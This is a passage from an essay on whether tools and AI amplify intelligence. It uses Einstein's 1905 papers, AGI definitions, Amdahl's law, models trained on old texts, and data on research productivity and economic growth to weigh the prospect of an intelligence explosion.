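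Hutter also doubts that people with machines would remain a distinct category. He thinks the capability of a brain with technology attached might explode, but that the growth would come from the artificial part, until the biological part became superfluous. Human-computer interfaces would therefore amplify intelligence only for a time, much as Licklider expected his partnership of people and computers to be temporary. In terms of the four baselines, aided performance would rise sharply while unaided performance barely changed, and it would become increasingly odd to credit the result to the person.

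### The human in definitions of general intelligence

People who define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with a range of abilities as wide as a person's, also have to choose a human to compare it with. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) choose "a well-educated adult" and ask whether an AI can match this person's range and skill. They explicitly reject the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated people as the standard, so their standard resembles Bostrom's human baseline, not his civilisation baseline. They divide thinking into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. This division is based on a theory that psychologists built from over a century of data on human test scores.

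OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on this scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, a higher standard than having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it.

They also treat tools very differently from Bostrom, who allows his representative adult a search engine. When an AI system looks facts up with one, they call this a "capability contortion", because the search can hide how poorly the system recalls what it learned in training and how little it remembers of its own past. Einstein similarly relied on looking facts up. Asked for the speed of sound in 1921, he replied that he did not carry facts in his head that he could find in any textbook.

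Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason for being strict. They want to find the weak parts of an artificial mind, just as a doctor testing someone's memory takes away the notebook. But anyone who wants to know how much a system can get done has to let it use its tools. Comparing an AI without a search engine to a person who has one, or the other way round, can make the same system look backward or brilliant.

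This definition also is not meant to mark the start of an explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly better systems. They think some important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. This is consistent with Good's weaker condition, that a machine only has to be better than people at designing machines.

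Researchers at Google DeepMind led by Meredith Ringel Morris use several levels instead of a single standard. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Comparing systems with skilled adults matters because most people know no Finnish, for example, so a program could translate it better than the average person and still translate it badly. But if the skilled adults may use the latest AI tools, the baseline rises with each new release, and a system could drop a level without getting any worse.

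OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The humans in this definition are people at work, who normally have the tools their employers provide. The set of valuable tasks also changes over time. Businesses once paid rooms full of clerks to do arithmetic, and few would now count that as valuable work for a person. A system could therefore take over most of the paid work of one decade and be measured against a different list of tasks in the next.

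In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to stop using humans as the baseline. Like Chollet, they argue that human intelligence is specialised, and they add that people think it is general because they can't see their own blind spots. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have objected that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

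They propose to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, instead of checking off the tasks it can already do. This suits the question of an explosion better, because a system that learns faster may also find it easier to make its next improvement. But their definition still relies on a human baseline, since it requires a system that can learn "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", plus useful tasks that humans can't do. They don't say which humans or with which tools, though Carlsen would be much harder to beat at chess if he could use a chess program on his phone.

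### When is a machine superhuman?

The word "superhuman" has a clear meaning in chess. An average serious player has a rating of about 1500, the best human about 2840 and the best programs about 3700, so the best programs outplay everyone. The meaning is less clear in medicine. In 2017, researchers compared CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so the program was better at this task than over 99% of humanity, but at least one person could still beat it.

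If "superhuman" means better than anyone alive, a program can become superhuman without improving. Suppose that only one radiologist in the world is better than a program. If she dies, the program becomes superhuman, although its code hasn't changed. Defining "superhuman" as better than anyone who has ever lived avoids this problem, but nobody can test a program against that standard, because most of those people are dead.

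Cost matters as well. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved 87.5% of a set of ARC-AGI puzzles, visual logic problems that most people find fairly easy. People recruited online average about 64% on a comparable set. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. The result was impressive as reasoning, but at roughly 600 times the cost, o3 would not have replaced anyone paid to solve such puzzles.

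Human baselines become much less informative once machines are well past them. Manheim explains in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that grandmasters could once have graded a chess program by looking at its moves. By the late 1990s, the moves they preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless. A grandmaster who loses every game can't easily tell whether the program is slightly or vastly better. Programmers get around this by having the programs play one another, but physicists can't compare rival theories that way.

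Einstein has died, so researchers can't test how a laptop would have changed his work in 1905, or give him and a modern physicist the same problem. Apart from indirect tests, such as training a language model only on texts from before his discoveries, the best evidence is the historical record of what delayed him and how long each step took.

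## What modern tools would have changed for Einstein in 1905

Between March and September 1905, Einstein finished papers on light quanta, Brownian motion, special relativity, and the relation between mass and energy. Each required some calculation, knowledge of published work, experimental data, and a decision about which accepted idea to question. A laptop would have helped him far more with some of these tasks than with others.

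### What held up each paper

The March paper proposed that light of frequency ν behaves in some ways as if it came in separate packets of energy *h*ν, where *h* is a constant Max Planck introduced in 1900. Einstein reached this idea by comparing light with a gas. The chance of finding all *n* molecules of a gas in a chosen half of their box is (1/2)ⁿ. For high-frequency radiation of energy *E*, he found that the corresponding chance is (1/2)^(*E*/*h*ν), as if the radiation consisted of *E*/*h*ν independent pieces. The historian of physics John Norton calls this Einstein's "miraculous argument". It takes only a few pages of mathematics, so an algebra program would have saved him days at most.

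Einstein already knew the literature he needed, including Philipp Lenard's finding that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal without giving each of them more energy. But he lacked the data to confirm his prediction that the electrons' maximum energy would rise in a straight line with the frequency of the light. Nobody had good enough measurements until Robert Millikan published his in 1916, and even then Millikan did not believe in light quanta. A computer could not have done the laboratory work or overcome that disbelief.

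Brownian motion is the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In May, Einstein showed that if molecules cause it by knocking into the particles, a particle's average squared displacement in one direction should grow in proportion to time:

⟨*x*²⟩ = 2*Dt*,

where *D* depends on the temperature, the particle's size, the liquid's viscosity and the number of molecules in a standard amount of matter. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should wander about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute. Experimenters had been trying to measure the particles' speed, which was hopeless, because a particle changes direction far more often than anyone can see. Einstein's choice of what to measure mattered more than his algebra. Modern equipment would have helped afterwards, though. Jean Perrin's team confirmed the theory from 1908 onwards by following particles through a microscope and marking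 their positions by hand, work that a camera and tracking software could now do in an afternoon.

Software would have made the clearest difference to Einstein's doctoral thesis, which he finished in April. He used the viscosity of sugar solutions to estimate the number of molecules in a standard amount of matter, and his answer was only about a third of the modern value, partly because of poor data and partly because of a mistake in his algebra. Nobody noticed the mistake for more than five years, until experiments in Perrin's laboratory didn't match the formula and Einstein asked a colleague, Ludwig Hopf, to check it. An algebra program would probably have caught it the same day. *When a Language Model Learns to Derive Gravity* describes how a misplaced factor of two in a ten-page derivation can still waste months of later work. It reports that Hell and Thiele connected the language model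 Claude to the algebra program Maple and gave it worked examples, after which Claude solved most of their test problems on modified theories of gravity.

Special relativity would have gained much less. The June paper opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. In the theory of the day, a moving magnet created an electric field that drove a current through the coil. If the coil moved instead, there was no such field, yet the same current flowed. *Conrad Habicht 1914 Manuscript on Special Relativity and Einstein 1907 Reframing* (2026) describes the paper as a compact conceptual solution to this asymmetry. Einstein assumed that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and that light in empty space always travels at the same speed. He then used algebra, much of which a good school student can follow, to derive from these postulates that moving clocks run slow, moving objects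 shorten, and observers can disagree about which events are simultaneous.

The experimental results were old by 1905. *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) recounts that no consistent model of the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, could fit both Fizeau's experiment on light in moving water and Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the Earth's motion. Hendrik Lorentz had published a version of the equations of relativity in 1904, and Henri Poincaré had independently derived the complete form by 1905. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) shows that short German accounts of Lorentz's theory were available in Bern before Einstein submitted his paper. It also cites his friend Joseph Sauter, who remembered Einstein's joy when his results agreed with Lorentz's formulae. A search engine could have brought Einstein the equations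 sooner, but Lorentz and Poincaré already had them and both kept the aether.

*On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) goes further and reconstructs the theory using reasoning available in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. That reasoning is much easier to find when one already knows the result, but the reconstruction suggests that neither data nor calculation was the main obstacle. Einstein's recollections support this. He had puzzled over light since he was 16, when he imagined chasing a beam of it, and he finished the paper about five weeks after a conversation with Besso made him see that the problem lay in the concept of time. A machine that did all the remaining work instantly would have saved only those five weeks of the ten years.

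In the three-page September paper on mass and energy, a body at rest sends out two equal flashes of light in opposite directions, with total energy *L*. To someone moving past at speed *v*, the flashes carry more energy, *L*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The extra must come from the body's energy of motion, and at low speeds it is about ½(*L*/*c*²)*v*². Since energy of motion is ½*mv*², the body has lost a mass of *L*/*c*². Einstein suggested testing this with radium. But a gram of radium gives off about 100 calories of heat an hour, so it would lose only about 0.04 millionths of a gram in a year. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton directly checked the result in 1932, when they split lithium nuclei with a particle accelerator.

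A search engine might have saved Einstein more time before 1905. From 1902 to 1904 he published three papers on statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of molecules behave. He later said that he would not have published them if he had known a book by the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. AI systems are now good at finding such forgotten or unfamiliar work. Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes* reports that GPT-5 found a 1980s paper that solved a problem thought to be unsolved, and settled another problem with a few lines from a German paper of the 1960s. However, Einstein used the methods he had worked out for himself in those three papers in his work on light quanta and Brownian motion, so reading Gibbs might have saved him some months but left him with less practice.

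### How much a faster tool can speed up the whole

If a tool makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Suppose a physicist spends half of a ten-hour job on calculation and gets a computer that calculates a million times faster. The job still takes just over five hours, so the gain is a factor of about 2, and a computer a thousand times faster again would save less than another second.

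| Share of the work the tool speeds up | Gain if the tool is 10 times faster | Gain if it is 1,000,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 999 |

Nobody recorded how Einstein divided his time. If the five weeks are a fair upper limit on what software could have taken over, the special relativity paper belongs in the top row. This estimate is rough, because he did not spend ten years on one problem, and better access to papers might have shortened the years of puzzling. It also leaves out the work that a tool adds. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) warns that AI may produce results faster than scientists can understand and check them, which would make the slow part of research longer.

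The four-colour theorem belongs in the bottom row. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that they are. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which had to appear in any map that might need five colours. They then used a computer to show that none of them could occur in a smallest map that needed five. The largest arrangements had a ring of 14 countries around them, and four colours can fill such a ring in 199,291 essentially different ways. A person checking one colouring a minute, 40 hours a week, would need over a year and a half for a single arrangement. The computer took about 1,200 hours for the whole list.

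Appel and Haken still had to find a strategy that reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list. But the question was 124 years old, everyone agreed on what would count as an answer, and most of the remaining work was checking. Nobody had asked Einstein to give up absolute time in 1905, and no amount of checking would have shown that he should.

The formula has an important limitation: it assumes the job stays the same size. People with faster computers usually take on bigger jobs, as the computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988. A physicist who still spends half of each day on calculation can now do a million times as much of it in the same hours. Einstein's theory of gravity is an example. He published its equations in 1915, but working out in full what they imply for two colliding black holes took more calculation than he could have done by hand in a lifetime. Nobody managed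 it until Frans Pretorius simulated a merger on a computer in 2005. Ten years later, detectors picked up gravitational waves from a real collision, and physicists used such simulations to interpret the signal.

This objection refutes the argument from Amdahl's law that computers have only doubled what physicists can do. It gives less support to the claim that tools would have produced relativity sooner, because nearly all of the additional work is calculation, and that calculation mostly opens up problems for which someone already has the equations.

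### Does the tool belong to the thinker?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that something outside the head is part of a person's mind if it does a job that people would call thinking if it happened inside. Their argument is one answer to the objection that the physicist who simulates a black hole has not become more intelligent, because the computer did the work. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers saw no important difference between the two. They added conditions, including that Otto always has the notebook with him and trusts what it contains.

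The main objection, from the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, is that being connected to a mind differs from being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to get through a long calculation, but the pencil is not doing mathematics. They also pointed out that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack, such as a tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list best. Clark replied that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because it guides his actions, not merely because he carries it around.

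Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, a physicist's own notes might count as part of the physicist's mind, and so might a program the physicist has relied on for years. A search result that needs checking first probably would not. The pen and papers on Einstein's desk might count too. Clark and Chalmers's argument therefore supports treating a person's performance with tools as their own, but it does not show that anyone's intelligence is growing quickly.

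Fulbright (2022), in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, tries to quantify what the tool adds. His augmentation factor is the machine's cognitive work divided by the human's, *W*ᴄ/*W*ʜ. It is zero for a person working alone and rises above 1 when the machine does more than half the work. Fulbright thinks the factor has so far been below 1 and will soon pass it. He measures cognitive work by how much a process changes the structure of information, but concedes that this is so hard to calculate that the factor is useless in practice.

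Fulbright therefore turned to results, giving 46 students ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from damaging the grass at a shooting range. A third got only the problem, a third also got five hints, and a third got ten. He had decided in advance to look for solutions that changed the target, such as making it out of fertiliser. Students with hints were 74% better at producing such solutions, which he calls cognitive accuracy, and 27% better at avoiding others, which he calls cognitive precision. But the hints were a printed list, and he had chosen them to steer students towards changing the target, so the experiment mainly shows that people follow good hints. The method would be hard to apply to Einstein, because someone would have to know the preferred answer before he did.

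The writer Venkatesh Rao prefers to think of AI as stored experience. A model trained on more text or more games than anyone could get through in a lifetime gives its user some of that experience, and Rao calls the result "superhistory". He suggests that Magnus Carlsen, who grew up practising against chess programs, might be 200 years old as a player, though he admits he made the number up. This is a good description of what a physics student gains today, since a term's lectures can teach what took Einstein ten years. More stored experience may not have helped Einstein himself, though. Physicists had assumed absolute time in almost everything they had written by 1905, and someone with a thousand years' experience of that physics might have found it harder to doubt.

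### A thousand years of Einstein

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a version of this thought experiment in which Einstein gets more time. He imagines a simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original, and he thinks it would clearly be superintelligent in theoretical physics.

*Einstein-Years*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, tests this idea against Einstein's 76 years of life. He transformed physics in 1905 and again over the following decade, and his later challenges to quantum mechanics were fruitful. He then spent decades looking for a unified theory and, in the blogger's judgement, made no useful progress. The blogger doubts that age was the reason, and suggests that Einstein's background and interests suited certain problems but eventually led him to a theory that was not going to work. On this view, even a thousand years of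 Einstein's work might stop producing useful results at some point.

One life is weak evidence, and Einstein's later years were not quite that unproductive. He had been working on unified theories for about a decade when he co-wrote the 1935 paper on what physicists now call entanglement, one of his most cited. The blogger also contrasts him with physicists as a group, who developed the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, in the same century. Besides their variety, those physicists had particle accelerators and far more working time. Ten thousand physicists working for 50 years put in half a million years.

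The blogger's conclusion is close to Aaronson's, however. A computer that could simulate one physicist could, with more resources, simulate a community of them with different backgrounds, and new members could take over when the old ones got stuck. Such a community would be a much stronger candidate for an intelligence explosion than one very fast Einstein, but it would still have to wait for experiments, as Einstein waited for Millikan's.

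### The comparison as a test of AI

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf asks whether a machine could have taken Einstein's place. He writes that he was an excellent student who could predict exam questions, but found himself a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are building the same kind of student. Einstein's assumption that light has the same speed for everyone went against common sense, and Wolf doubts that a system trained to give expected answers would propose it. He wants tests that require a model to ask a good new question, instead of exams with known answers.

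Wolf also wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, a claim that quickly became outdated. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a *Nature* feature. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions, but he thought it had still combined ideas from existing mathematics. Wolf had expected AI to find elegant proofs soon, but he did not count them as breakthroughs like Einstein's.

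In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein sketched how discovery works, with experience at the bottom and axioms at the top. No logical path leads from experience to the axioms, only an intuitive jump. Scientists then deduce consequences from the axioms and test them. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at generalising from data and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a mechanism for the jump. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly have derived general relativity's consequences if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) find AI systems that predict and systems that discover equations, but none that has invented a new mathematical framework for physics. They attribute the trend towards pure prediction partly to what people have chosen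 to build, so it need not be a permanent limit. By November 2026, *The Socratic PAUSE* described AI as contributing to every step in Einstein's sketch.

Hassabis has proposed a direct test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the target. The essay predicts that the model would fail, because it would look for solutions within the old framework instead of giving up absolute time.

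The 1901 version is the better test of whether a machine can decide what to question, because a model with a 1911 cutoff could read about several of Einstein's jumps. By the end of 1911, he had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and a prediction that gravity bends light. The remaining work was largely a search for the right equations. Einstein considered something close to them in 1912 but wrongly rejected it. Software that worked out what a set of equations implied might have spared him part of that detour.

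Several groups have trained language models on old texts. *GPT-1905* comes closest to Einstein's situation. It has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on about 40 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1905. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM and compared it with other such models. They asked each model about historical events before and after its cutoff, and counted the answers that gave correct information not already in the question.

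| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Earlier events it knew | Later events it knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The last column should be zero, but modern knowledge gets in through editors' introductions, wrong dates and library records. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a volume that the catalogue had dated by the first year of its long-running series. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) report that facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany got into their model, although they had tried to filter out everything after 1930. They also found that modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern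 facts. The leaks are small, but one paragraph from a later textbook could be enough for a model to pass Hassabis's test.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has come closest to running this experiment. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect to it, and looked for signs of quantum theory and relativity in its answers. 张 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of March 1905. The model mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but didn't connect the phenomena.

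Hla's questions also gave the model a lot of help. He chose the photoelectric effect out of everything in nineteenth-century physics because he knew what it would lead to, and he included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which dates from after the model's cutoff. Even a perfectly clean training set cannot prevent this kind of leak. A fair test would give the model all of physics as of 1901 and let it find the problem itself.

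Its failure is weak evidence too, because these models are tiny and were trained on little relevant text. Talkie can write only the simplest computer programs from examples. TypewriterLM's training text is nearly all in English, and only 0.13% of it comes from scientific papers, whereas much of the physics Einstein read was in German. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Today's best systems are far more capable, but no one can erase their knowledge of later physics. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove what it knows.

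One way around this is to invent the physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) places current models in made-up worlds and tests separately whether they can find a regularity, state it and use it to make predictions. In a similar test, Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a smaller model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It learned to predict orbits, but when they looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different, wrong law for each system.

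## Whether science and the economy have sped up

If better tools had set off an explosion in which the growth rate keeps rising, science and the economy should grow by a larger percentage each generation. One person's work is too small a sample to show such a trend. Researchers have looked for it in whole industries, in millions of papers and patents, and in estimates of world output going back two thousand years.

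### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

If an industry keeps growing at the same rate while it employs more and more researchers, each researcher must be contributing less to growth. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a highly paid engineer counts as more than one researcher.

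Their best-known case is the computer chip. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, doubling every two years. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year.

Crops and medicine show a similar pattern. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, yields of the main American crops rose an average of 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Bloom and colleagues measured progress against cancer and heart disease in years of life saved, and found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 1.2 to 25. They calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. Over a century, that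 would take about 200 times as many researchers.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result for chips depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because that number was rising over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their claim is about how hard it is to sustain exponential growth.

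The dispute over the unit matters little to whether an explosion has happened. However one counts ideas, chips improved by about 35% a year throughout, and an accelerating explosion would have raised that percentage. In the other two cases, crop yields and life expectancy, the percentage fell. Guzey and colleagues note that crop yields grew in a straight line, which means by a shrinking percentage each year. American life expectancy rose by 0.38 years per year in the first half of the twentieth century, but by only 0.18 between 1950 and 2010.

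Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether growth is a good measure of ideas, since a company may invent something useful that few people buy. Their study matched patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same overall pattern that Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per research dollar went up. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained about 4.8% more. A firm's patents also predicted its growth as well as they ever had, but the part of growth that a firm's own patents do not explain declined.

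Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, because firms could have been patenting more trivial inventions. Breakthrough patents rose too. Asterisk, writing about an earlier draft, reports that since 1977 patents per research dollar have risen 50% overall and 200% for breakthroughs, though the first figure is too noisy to be sure of. Over forty years, these are gains of about 1% and 3% a year. If these gains are real, tools and accumulated knowledge have made research somewhat more productive, but not explosively so. Patents also leave out most of science, including theories such as Einstein's relativity, which can't be patented.

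The dispute affects what to expect from AI. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the main constraint is how little each researcher adds, and a large enough number of AI researchers could overcome it. If the problem is getting good inventions into use, the same AI researchers might produce many inventions but much less growth.

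### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

A different approach looks at what kind of discoveries people make. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. They assumed that when a discovery replaces earlier work, later authors cite it without citing the papers it was based on. Their index for a given paper is

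CD = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ)/(*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ),

where *N*ᵢ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only its references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. It runs from −1 for work that purely consolidates to 1 for work that makes its predecessors obsolete.

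The average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field of science. In the physical sciences, it dropped from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same, and the average fell because the number of other papers grew. This suggests that breakthroughs did not become less frequent, even though having far more researchers with far better tools did not make them far more frequent either.

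Much of the decline may come from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't be counted as citing its predecessors, so it scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Databases missed references more often in the early years. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports that 98% of the papers with a perfect score, measured over ten years, had no recorded references, and argues that these papers drive the decline. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) corrects for a similar problem in the patent data and finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

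*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, a 2025 reply, defends the original finding with regressions that allow for papers without references. It estimates that such papers score about 0.69 higher than others. With that allowance, the average in the late 1960s was only about 0.01 lower than in 1945, compared with the headline fall of 0.36 in the physical sciences. So the critics seem to be right that missing references account for much of the early decline, even if some of it is real.

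Reference lists have also grown longer, so a later author is more likely to cite at least one of a paper's predecessors. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that this biases the index downwards. Park, Leahey and Funk anticipated the problem in their preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), and tried to correct for it by subtracting the average number of references from *N*ₖ. Better tools may make this bias worse, because a physicist who can search a century of papers in seconds will find more old work to cite, and each extra citation can make someone else's discovery look less disruptive. The index is therefore a poor test of whether tools amplify thinking.

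### Two thousand years of growth

Over a longer period, growth has sped up enormously. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output from the year 1 onwards in *The World Economy* (2001). The last column of the table shows how long output would take to double at each growth rate.

| Period | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | about 7,000 years |
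| 1000–1820 | 0.22% | 315 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.85% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.91% | 14 years |
| 1973–1998 | 3.01% | 23 years |

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the land feed more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. For most of history, population did grow faster as it got larger. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion. The curve was more than 10% too high by 2000, because richer families had begun to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half.

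If Kremer was right, much of the historical acceleration happened because there were more people to come up with ideas, and better tools contributed partly by keeping more people alive. That fits Tyler's idea of civilisation as one improving system better than the example of a lone physicist with a laptop.

The early figures are very uncertain. Nobody recorded world output in the year 1000, so Maddison mostly assumed that people lived close to subsistence and multiplied that income by population estimates. In 2023 the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued that many of those population estimates have little evidence behind them. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has pointed out that such data cannot show whether growth sped up smoothly or stayed slow and fairly steady for thousands of years, then jumped with the industrial revolution. Hanson fitted the record with separate exponential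 phases for hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before.

Smooth acceleration would suggest that civilisation's feedback loop normally speeds itself up, whereas a few jumps would suggest that it usually doesn't. Early growth must have been slow in either case, even if we set Maddison's estimates aside. Growth of just 1% a year would multiply output about 21,000 times in a thousand years, so an economy that had grown at that rate since the year 1000 must have begun with almost nothing. The data on the slowdown since 1973 are much better. The world economy grew faster in the 25 years before the personal computer than in the 25 years after, which anyone who thinks computers have accelerated it has to explain.

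### Output per hour in 2026

The most recent figures come from the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that labour productivity, or output per hour of work, was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In December, it raised this to 2.4% (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly growth is volatile, and the first estimate for this quarter was 3.6%.

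American labor productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2%.

AI probably explains only a small part of the recent improvement. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) sees faint signs of productivity gains from AI, but calls them "debatable and not large". He finds much clearer effects on demand, since companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment.

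In July, Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity is now about 5% higher than it would be if it had kept growing at 1.5% a year, so on his estimate AI accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical, finding no "AI miracle" in the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025.

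Yet AI is already producing research results. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as one example of how AI tools are speeding up research. A proof like that adds almost nothing to output per hour in the year it appears, just as Maxwell's equations did little for the economy of the 1860s.

### Weak tools or harder problems

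Growth could have stayed flat because tools do not help researchers much, or because they help a great deal with problems that have become much harder. The formula that Bloom and colleagues use can be split to show both possibilities:

growth rate = *L* × *T*/*D*,

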